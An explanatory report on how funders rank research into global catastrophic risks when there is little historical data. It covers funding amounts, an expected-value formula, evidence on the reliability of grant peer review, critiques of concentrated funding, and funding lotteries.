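# How research on global catastrophic risks is prioritised when historical data are scarce

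## What must a funder estimate to rank research on global catastrophes?

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously harm human well-being across the world. Common examples are nuclear war, a large asteroid impact, an accident with advanced AI, and an engineered pandemic, which would start from a pathogen that people had built or altered. Researchers study how likely such events are, how they would unfold, and what could prevent them or make them less severe. Funders have to choose which of these studies to pay for, which is hard because nobody can count the disasters that successful research prevents.

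Researchers also haven't agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, review the competing thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who brought the term into use, proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation later suggested 10% of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues 25%. The threshold determines how many past cases researchers can learn from. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 100 million people, which is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but only 5.4% of the population at the time. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million, so whether it reaches 10 million deaths depends on which estimate is used. The only events Sundaram and Mani list above 10% of the population are the Black Death and a much-contested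 prehistoric population crash, which some link to the eruption of Mount Toba.

### Who pays, and how much

The field is small and has grown fast. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, briefly surveyed groups that worked on such risks in general, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) put their combined budgets at a few million dollars a year. The grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, now spends far more than that by itself. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and the growth of those fields in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Not all of this money funds research. Berger's *2025 Letter from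 the CEO* (2026) put the organisation's giving across all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, so AI and biosecurity received about two-fifths of the total.

Other funders are smaller or newer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). In mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what Zaremba calls "AI resilience" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. That programme covers engineered pandemics and control over AI models, but also cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Money for nuclear risk is much scarcer. When a group of funders pooled their resources and invited proposals, they received nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects, for a total of $5.44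 million, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*.

The literature is also small. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), some only in passing. After filtering out unrelated documents, they found that output rose from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

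### What medical funders can count

Funders of medical research face an easier version of the same problem because people fall ill and die of diseases such as malaria, stroke and cancer every year. Epidemiologists add up the damage in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of life that a population loses to illness, disability and early death. A disease's share of all DALYs is a rough measure of need, which funders can compare with the disease's share of research.

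Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, compared research with disease burden across 16 groups of diseases, using 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021. Their measure of mismatch is zero when every group has the same share of research as of DALYs. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the distribution of disease burden moved closer to that of research, which hardly changed. When they recalculated the mismatch with research shares held at their 1999 values, it fell almost exactly as before. When they held the disease burden constant instead, it did not fall at all.

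*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, which covers 204 countries and territories, gives a more favourable picture of medical science. It reports that the responsiveness of research to domestic disease burden has more than doubled since 1990. This result concerns whether countries study their own diseases, while the earlier one concerns how the world divides its effort, so both may be right. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of health research, DALYs accounted for about 39% of the variation in funding in 1999 and 33% in 2006, according to *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, a later comparison of 27 diseases, found that funding was still only very weakly correlated with burden.

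A measure of need, then, lets people notice when funding doesn't follow need, though it doesn't guarantee that funding will. Critics can show with numbers that cardiovascular disease gets less research than its burden would warrant, and that cancer gets more. Research can also respond when the measure changes sharply. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes Covid-19, rose from about 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and the group's share of disease research rose from 3% to 12% or more. For a global catastrophe, a funder who waited for such a change would be too late, because it would appear only after the harm. Tables of past deaths, for example, have no entry for an AI catastrophe.

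### Five estimates and a cost

Without a record of harm, a funder has to build the measure of need out of estimates. The social value of research is the expected benefit of a project to everyone, which here means mainly the expected harm that it prevents. Per dollar, it is a product:

*value per dollar = probability × harm × removable share × chance of success × chance of use ÷ cost*

To rank projects, a funder must estimate five quantities for each one. Probability is the chance of the catastrophe in a given year, and harm is the damage if it occurs. The removable share is the fraction of that risk that new knowledge could remove if people had it and used it. The chance of success is the chance that the project yields this knowledge, and the chance of use is the chance that a government, company or laboratory then acts on it. Because these quantities are multiplied together, a project is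 worthless if any of them is zero, and a tenfold error in one causes a tenfold error in the result.

In grant peer review, experts in the field assess a research proposal's chance of success before a funder awards money. They look mostly at whether the method is sound, the team is competent and the work is feasible. How accurately they predict results is disputed. Many review forms also include a question about the importance of the problem, but few include one about the probability of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Some funders do not use outside panels. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs approval from one person besides the staff member who leads the investigation.

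A funder can also roughly estimate the chance of success for a whole problem instead of a single proposal. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised a method for problems whose difficulty nobody knows, and *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* gives the simple version. The funder multiplies the yearly benefit of a solution by the chance of finding one before total effort has grown by some multiple, then divides the result by current yearly spending times the natural logarithm of that multiple. The paper's example is nuclear fusion, with a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth (0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

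The logarithm implies diminishing returns, since each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. The formula uses a yearly benefit because someone will probably solve a soluble problem eventually, and extra money mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. For a catastrophe, the yearly benefit would be its annual probability times the harm it would cause times the share of that expected harm that a solution could remove. The formula assumes that people would use the answer.

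A funder can get probability and harm from a hazard model, a quantitative estimate of how often a harmful event will occur and how much harm it will do. Modellers work from past events where there are any, and otherwise from chains of assumptions or expert judgement. The probability and the harm must describe the same event. Sundaram and Mani cite two probabilities for volcanoes this century. Cassidy and Mani's figure, 1 in 6, is for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, while the philosopher Toby Ord's, 1 in 10,000, is for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A funder who multiplied the first probability by the harm of Ord's catastrophe would badly overrate research on volcanoes.

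Estimating harm also requires a moral choice about how much the long-run future counts. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is worth having if it also helps someone to engineer a pandemic. In one version of his model, using subject specialists' forecasts, faster science was not worth having if the future was worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Using another group's much lower forecasts, the future had to be worth vastly more than that before the answer changed. The removable share can also be negative, as in Clancy's pandemic example, because some research adds to the risk.

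Neither reviewers nor hazard modellers estimate the removable share or the chance of use, and often nobody else does. In 2014, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no strong understanding of how additional funding would translate into reductions in risk. The removable share is hard to estimate partly because it depends on where in a chain of events the knowledge would help. Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose analysis Sundaram and Mani describe, treat an asteroid impact as a global catastrophe only if several things go wrong together: nobody has the technology to counter it, dust spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight disrupts the world's food supply. Projects on deflecting asteroids and on growing food without sunlight concern the same hazard, but there's no reason to expect their removable shares to match.

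Recent modelling still relies on judgement to estimate how much research reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI development as a process in which safety research builds up knowledge, which scales down the hazard. Its reference case has a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The strength of the research effect depends on a parameter of 0.086116 per month, fitted to a judgement about risk. The parameter's five significant figures come from that fitting, not from any measurement of what safety research has so far prevented.

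Health economists have a better tool for estimating the chance that research will be used. In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) value a proposed study by whether its result could change a decision. If a health programme would be worth running whatever the study found, the study has no value, however uncertain its question. They applied this method to HIV self-testing in Malawi. A study of the programme's costs could avert 67,000 DALYs if it informed the decision within a year. Research on outcomes could avert 12,000, but only if it ran alongside the programme. The method requires knowing which decision the research would inform and who would make it, and a funder of research on catastrophes may not know either.

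### Two proposals compared

In an example with invented numbers, a funder with $1 million must choose between two $1 million proposals. Proposal A concerns a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, and proposal B concerns one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Either catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The reviewers prefer B and think it is twice as likely to succeed as A. Lacking better estimates, the funder assumes that the removable share of the risk is the same for both proposals and that their results are equally likely to be used.

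| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm | 100 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
| Expected deaths per year | 100,000 | 100 |
| Removable share | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of use | 50% | 50% |
| Expected deaths averted per year, for $1 million | 1,000 | 2 |

A is worth 500 times as much as B. The reviewers could hardly have changed the ranking, because a chance of success cannot exceed 100%, while hazards differ by factors of thousands. If they had been certain that B would succeed and had given A a 1% chance, A would still have been worth ten times as much as B.

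A's lead depends on the thousandfold gap between the two hazards, however. If the estimate for A is a thousand times too high, or the one for B a thousand times too low, the risks are equal and B comes out ahead by the reviewers' factor of two. Real estimates disagree on something like this scale. Clancy drew on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half specialists and half "superforecasters" (generalists with a good record on short-term questions), debated such risks at length. By his calculation, the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the estimate of A's hazard had come from the specialists and the superforecasters were right, A's lead would shrink from a factor of 500 to less than 4.

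Uncertainty can raise a low estimate by a much larger factor than it lowers a high one, though, because a funder who ranks by expected value averages over all the possibilities, and the high ones dominate an average. If there is an even chance that A's hazard is 1 in 1,000,000, A loses only half its value. B is more sensitive. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that a tiny figure is suspect when a flaw in the argument is much more likely than the event. If there is 1 chance in 100 that the argument for B's hazard is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the average is about 11 in a million. That is eleven times the original figure, and with A's value halved, A is worth about 45 times as much as B. The proposals would be level only if the funder saw about an even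 chance that B's hazard is as large as A's.

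## How well do peer-review scores predict the results of research?

In the example of the two proposals, the funder accepted the reviewers' judgement that B was twice as likely to succeed as A. A funder has more reason to trust such judgements if different reviewers give the same proposal similar scores, and if proposals with better scores go on to produce better research. Most of the evidence on these two points comes from medicine and biology. Peer review decides an estimated 95% or more of academic medical research funding, according to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018), a review of 105 papers.

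### How a panel produces a score

Many of the studies use data from the NIH, whose standard project grant is the R01. Committees of scientists, called study sections, first judge the scientific merit of each proposal. The NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, then decide what to fund (Brookings, 2023).

About three members of the committee read each proposal closely before the meeting. They score its significance, investigators, innovation, approach and research environment from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and also score its overall impact. The committee uses these first scores to set aside the weaker proposals, often 40 to 50% of them, without discussion. The assigned readers present the rest at the meeting, and the committee debates them. Every member without a conflict of interest then gives a final score, including those not assigned to read the proposal.

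The mean of the final scores determines the proposal's percentile, which is its rank among all the proposals that the committee reviewed that year. Each institute funds proposals in order, starting from the lowest (best) percentile, until its money runs out. The point where it stops is the funding line, which has seldom been above the 20th percentile and at some institutes has been near the 10th. Institutes also fund some proposals that score worse than the line, and these made up 13% of the R01 proposals they funded between 2003 and 2007.

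Most other funders also rank proposals by their mean score, which gives a single objector a lot of power. Suppose lower scores are better, and nine reviewers give a proposal a 2 while the tenth gives it a 7. Its mean is 2.5, so it ranks below a proposal with six 2s and four 3s, whose mean is 2.4.

### How far reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. A proposal's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer's scores matched the number of weaknesses they listed, but one reviewer could give a 2 and another a 4 for a similar list.

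Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel into agreement, but different panels still disagreed. Slides published by NIH (2017) give figures from an earlier paper by the same group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a panel's view depended on who was on it. Discussion also may not change many funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

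Zero agreement sounds like proof that peer review is a lottery, but the 25 applications were an unusual set. The NIH had funded all of them, some at once and others after revision, so the reviewers never saw a really weak one. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how much this matters. Researchers usually measure agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

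*reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal ÷ number of reviewers)*

In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues found that a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34. This means that of every 100 units of variance in scores, 34 come from differences between proposals and 66 from the reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the 66 units to 22, which raises reliability to 34 ÷ (34 + 22), or 0.61. A smaller sample of 72 applications to another American reviewing body gave almost the same result.

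If somebody removes the weaker proposals and the rest differ only a tenth as much, reliability falls to 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 22), or 0.13, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the real data, reliability fell to about zero when Erosheva and colleagues kept only the best 70% or so of applications.

Reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones fairly well, but they can barely distinguish between the good ones. This is a problem for a funder whose cutoff falls among the good proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports the same pattern for pairs of reviewers, who agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 81 to 82% of cases when it was poor, but in only 33 to 35% when it was among the best. Part of that gap is an artefact of the scoring scale. The "unfundable" range was about three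 times as wide as the "fundable" range, so two reviewers could give a poor proposal quite different scores and still agree that it was unfundable.

More reviewers would make scores more reliable, but a funder would need a lot of them. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The NIH had funded half of the proposals in the form the reviewers saw. It had rejected the other half in that form but funded later versions. Overall impact scores from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would have taken 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The reviewers worked alone, so the experiment tests the first step of the NIH process but not the panel meeting that follows.

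The largest recent study suggests the problem isn't limited to the NIH. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65, close to the figure for the full range of NIH applications. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, a health charity, 14.

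Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement between reviewers, and found that the obvious explanations accounted for little of it. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so retraining the harsh or lenient ones would achieve little. Reviewers the funder had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than the rest. Most of the disagreement seemed to come from the applications themselves and from ordinary variability in human judgement. Some of the disagreement may be useful, since reviewers with different expertise notice different flaws.

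Studies that compare whole panels are less reassuring than they look, because most proposals are rejected and panels can agree on rejections by chance. In those Guthrie and colleagues describe, two independent panels reached the same funding decision on 65 to 69% of proposals in one case and 83% in another. If each of two panels funded one proposal in five at random, they would agree on 68% of them (both would fund 4% and both would reject 64%).

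### Scores and later citations

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so it matters more whether their scores predict results. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of this, using 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that when a proposal's score was one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points), the grant led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents.

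Better scores still predicted more citations when Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. They made these adjustments because good scores might go to famous scientists, who would collect citations whatever they proposed. Adjusting for publications weakened the link between scores and citations, and the remaining adjustments barely changed it. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

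Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only grants at the 20th percentile or better, arguing that stricter funding lines had made the rest irrelevant. This removed a quarter of the sample and left 102,740 grants. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better did stand out from the rest, but 17% of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero produced no citations.

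Much of the conflict between these two results comes from the units. Grants in Li and Agha's data drew an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, because a few grants drew thousands and many drew very few. Fifteen per cent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.076 of a standard deviation. Squaring 0.076 gives roughly the share of the variation that the score explains, which is 0.6%. A difference of 15% between averages and an explained share of about 1% are therefore nearly the same finding.

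The range of scores in a sample also affects how well they appear to predict results. Li and Agha's sample included grants with poor scores, which the NIH would be unlikely to fund today, and it is easier to tell a 5th-percentile proposal from a 45th than from a 15th. Fang and colleagues accept that scores carry some information over the full range, but criticise their use between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where funders set their cutoffs.

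Neither team could fully rule out other explanations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the possibility that prestige explains the success of the top 2%, because well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments should remove most of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding lines got stricter, so later grants would have had better scores and more citations for unrelated reasons. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year, so the true link between scores and citations within their narrower band may be even weaker than they found.

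Peer-review scores help funders more when they make many grants. An agency that awards thousands can expect a useful gain from following the scores because the noise averages out, but a funder choosing between two proposals can't expect much. At Li and Agha's rate, a proposal at the 20th percentile would receive about 27% fewer citations than one at the very top. Reviewers who call one sound proposal twice as likely to succeed as another, as in the invented example, are claiming more than this evidence supports.

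Scores predicted results somewhat better in a smaller study. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) followed the 227 biomedical projects funded out of 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006. A median of ten reviewers had scored each project, compared with the three who read a typical NIH proposal closely. Projects with better mean scores earned more citations, and the statistical model predicted about twice the average number of citations for projects with the best scores.

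Barnett and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether proposals that divide reviewers produce better research. Such a proposal might be a risky project with large potential benefits, which a funder who looked only at the mean score would miss. They found no association between citations and either the standard deviation or the range of the scores. However, the test was limited because the sample contained only funded proposals. A proposal that one reviewer loved and nine disliked would have had too poor a mean score to be funded. The disagreement they could study came mostly from one reviewer marking down a proposal that the others liked, so it is still unclear whether a lone enthusiast is ever right.

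Guthrie and colleagues concluded from the literature as a whole that peer review is "at best" a weak predictor of future performance. Six of the studies they cite found no association between a panel's ranking and later publications or citations, and two found a weak one. Guthrie and colleagues also found evidence that peer review is biased against innovative research, and suggested that funders try allocating part of their budgets by lottery.

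All these tests cover only funded projects, so nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Researchers can instead compare funded and rejected applicants, but any difference in their later results could come from the money as well as from the reviewers' foresight. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* made this comparison for early-career awards in the United Kingdom, weighting the data so that winners and losers had similar backgrounds. The two groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations. The winners later brought in considerably more research income, but this may show only that one grant helps a scientist to get the next.

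Using peer review to screen out weak proposals is better supported by evidence than using it to rank strong ones, because reviewers agree more about serious flaws. Screening is useful to funders of research on catastrophes because a panel that spots an unworkable method keeps them from wasting the whole grant, however dangerous the hazard being studied.

The grants behind these citation studies also date from 2008 or earlier, when applicants had no language models to draft their proposals. If a clear, well-organised proposal used to be a sign of a careful scientist, it is probably a weaker sign now, and scores that depend on it may predict results less well. If reviewers relied on the same AI model, they could also agree more just because they shared its mistakes, so higher agreement alone would be poor evidence that reviewing had improved.

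### What citations leave out

Nearly all of these studies measure results by papers, citations and patents because they are easy to count. Li and Agha wrote that they would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but found this too difficult. Barnett and colleagues note that scientists often don't consider their most-cited work to be their best. Guthrie and colleagues cite one study that used a more practical outcome, the commercial success of early-stage technologies in small businesses. Reviewers' opinions predicted that only weakly too.

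Bendiscioli (2019) argues in *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* that funders and reviewers are often unclear about what they are selecting for. A panel might be trying to reward past achievement, find future leaders or serve a social goal, and a score that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

The gap is especially wide for research on catastrophes. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning. It is some evidence that the project succeeded, and weak evidence that anyone outside academia used the result. It doesn't measure the probability of the catastrophe, the harm, or the share of the risk that the knowledge could remove. A study of laboratory accidents might prevent a pandemic by persuading the ten laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens to change how they handle samples, yet collect only a dozen citations. A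 paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily might collect hundreds and add to the risk. The second project would count as the better grant under the measures that Li and Agha or Fang and colleagues used.

A funder could instead ask reviewers directly about the benefit to society. The US National Science Foundation has them judge a proposal's "broader impacts" as well as its intellectual merit, and three of the four Norwegian funders have used impact as one of their three criteria since 2019. But importance seems to be among the hardest things for reviewers to agree on. In Forscher and colleagues' experiment, it took 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 when rating a proposal's significance, compared with 12 when rating its overall impact. Reviewers agreed most about the investigators, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count.

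Mixed panels may make this harder. Research on catastrophes spans many disciplines, so a panel on pandemics might need virologists, engineers and political scientists. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, which analyses 39,280 review reports, finds that reviewers address the official criteria but vary considerably in how much attention they give each one. It warns that reviews from different disciplines may not be comparable, particularly on multidisciplinary panels. A virologist's score of 2 for a vaccine study may therefore not mean the same as a political scientist's 2 for a treaty study.

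## Does peer review work worse for risks without precedent?

Reviewers of research on engineered pandemics or AI accidents may well judge proposals less accurately than medical reviewers do, because they can learn from far fewer earlier projects that have visibly succeeded or failed. So far, the reasons for thinking this are mostly theoretical.

### Near and distant searches

Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, argues that funders and universities reward the wrong kind of research for risks without precedent. In what he calls a cold search, researchers work methodically through ideas close to those they already expect to succeed. In a hot search, they jump to distant ideas, including some that have failed before. For example, a cold searcher who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 would guess 9 next, while a hot searcher might also try 11, which would be right if the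 list were 1 followed by the odd primes. Currie cares most about how widely a whole community searches, and even cautious researchers can together explore a wide range of ideas if they start from very different assumptions.

He thinks peer review favours cold searches because it makes a scientist's income depend on people who share the field's assumptions. Applicants usually have to state their goals in advance, which is hard to do for exploratory work. They also can't risk many failures, since only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

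Currie argues that research on unprecedented risks needs hot searches because there are no past cases from which to build a model. The systems involved are also hard to study piece by piece. An extreme solar flare, for example, could knock out all satellites, and the damage would then spread through trade, transport and health care, with the effects in each depending on the others. Researchers also don't know whether they have listed all the hazards. Currie calls a science "well adapted" when its incentives suit what its researchers need to find out, and he thinks the science of existential risk is not well adapted.

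He takes much of his historical argument from Stanford's *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015). Until the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers lived on private wealth, patronage or another job, so they couldn't lose their living over their colleagues' disapproval. That changed when science became a profession. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for particular projects that a panel had approved, so scientists had to persuade their peers before they started work. Large laboratories then kept young researchers on their seniors' projects for longer. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led an NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002.

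The ages are indirect evidence, since longer training could also have raised them. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. This is more direct evidence, but some of the reviewers' preference may be justified, because a surprising claim needs stronger evidence than an expected one.

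Scientists tend to agree with Currie and Stanford. For *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) held group sessions with 57 researchers in the Netherlands, where 20 to 30% of grant applications succeeded, and Switzerland, where 50 to 60% did. All 11 groups in her analysis commented on novelty and risk, and most of the comments were negative. Participants said that people designed projects to win funding and took small steps from their published work. These are perceptions, and nobody in the sessions compared the projects that panels funded with those they rejected.

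It is harder to say whether bolder searching would help. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, argues that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli cast doubt on how widely Currie's account applies. Rovelli complained that theoretical physicists were too quick to set aside established knowledge and try new theories simply because nobody had ruled them out. If he is right, a field can do plenty of hot searching and still be in poor health. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. Currie admits that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

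The objection limits Currie's argument more than it defeats it. Distant searches matter most for finding hazards, or routes to disaster, that everyone has overlooked. Much other useful work doesn't require them. For instance, someone has to count laboratory accidents, and an ordinary review panel can judge whether the counting method is sound.

### Who can review the proposals

Funders may struggle to assemble a review panel for research on catastrophes. The field is so small that there can't be many experts who have neither worked nor competed with an applicant, and a funder that wanted enough reviewers for reliable scores would soon run out. Funders can recruit from neighbouring disciplines, but those reviewers may know the method without knowing the hazard.

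The people who know a hazard best may also have a stake in how it is assessed. Currie points out that scientists who warn of dangers in their own field risk driving away funding and recruits. For example, a virologist reviewing a study of accidents in virology laboratories has a reason to hope it finds few.

Reviewers may also depend on the same funder, and a larger panel can't solve that problem because averaging removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 units of variance in one reviewer's scores, 34 come from the quality of the proposals, 33 from individual judgement, and 33 from a preference that all the reviewers share, such as a liking for the kind of project their funder supports. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the individual part to 11 units and leaves the rest unchanged. The panel would seem to agree very well, with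 a reliability of (34 + 33) ÷ 78, or 0.86. But quality would explain only 34 ÷ 78, or 44%, of the variation in the average scores, and adding reviewers could never raise that above 51%.

Experience would normally expose a shared error like this. If cancer specialists favour a bad idea, for example, they will eventually see the trials fail. But an engineered pandemic will probably not occur whether reviewers favour good or bad ideas for preventing one, so they will learn nothing from its absence.

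Some proposals also contain details that a funder can't safely circulate. A plan to test which changes would make a virus spread more easily could help an attacker, and sharing it with a full committee increases the risk of a leak. If the applicant leaves out the dangerous details, the panel has to score the method without seeing all of it. The funder could instead show them only to a few cleared reviewers, but it would then lose the many independent judgments that a panel is meant to provide.

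### The critique of concentrated funding

The best-known criticism of the field's dependence on a few donors came from two people inside it, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) traced much of the field's money to a few very rich people. The billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded Open Philanthropy, which by December 2021 had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, who also sat on the advisory board of Kemp's centre.

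Cremer and Kemp mainly object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", in which failing to reach a technologically advanced future counts as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lives on sustainably for a billion years. They think few people hold this view but that it appeals to important funders. They also argue that rankings of speculative risks inevitably reflect the preferences of whoever does the ranking. As remedies, they recommend recruiting people with different values and backgrounds, avoiding conflicts of interest, and putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

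They anticipate the objection that scholars are free to explore unusual ideas because they don't make the decisions, and answer that the field's ideas had already reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. A more serious weakness is that they show where the money came from but don't test whether it changed anyone's conclusions. Donors may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them. This makes little difference for a review panel, though, because its members would share the same blind spots either way.

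Stanford thinks rich patrons once kept science varied, because their whims differed and few knew enough to dictate a method. Private money can therefore counter the caution of review panels. But this worked when there were many patrons who didn't take their views from a common source, and a field with one dominant funder lacks that protection.

Cremer and Kemp's case for diversity also has a gap. It relies on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. The model assumes that every solver can recognise a better answer on seeing it, but reviewers of research on unprecedented risks often cannot. Citizens' assemblies seem more useful for deciding which harms matter most than for judging whether a project will succeed.

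### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones, a funder could draw lots instead. Shahar Avin has argued for this in several papers. He tested the idea on a simulated landscape, a grid in which each position is a way of studying a topic and its height is the importance of what researchers would find there. Review panels tend to favour familiar approaches, while random choice spreads researchers more widely. In Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, funding that included random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. The advantage depends on the size of the landscape, which nobody knows for catastrophic risks. Avin concedes in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) that such models are fairly abstract.

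Funders have used lotteries only after some screening. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand began its Explorer Grants in 2013 and that the Volkswagen Foundation added a draw to its "Experiment!" programme in 2017. By early 2025 about a dozen funders had tried some form of lottery. The New Zealand council draws from all the proposals that its reviewers consider fundable. The Volkswagen Foundation funds outstanding proposals directly and draws from the other fundable ones. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding line.

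The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, has published some results from its lottery for grants of up to £10,000. Applications rose from about 600 a round before the lottery to more than 1,100, and about 60% of applicants passed the initial quality check to enter the draw. More scholars from ethnic minorities applied and won, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In 2025–26 the academy funded 244 projects, or 19% of applications. If 60% again passed the check, each application in the draw had about a one in three chance.

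These results show who applies and who wins, but not whether the winners did better or more original research than people chosen by a panel would have done. The lottery also may not have saved effort overall, because nearly twice as many people wrote applications.

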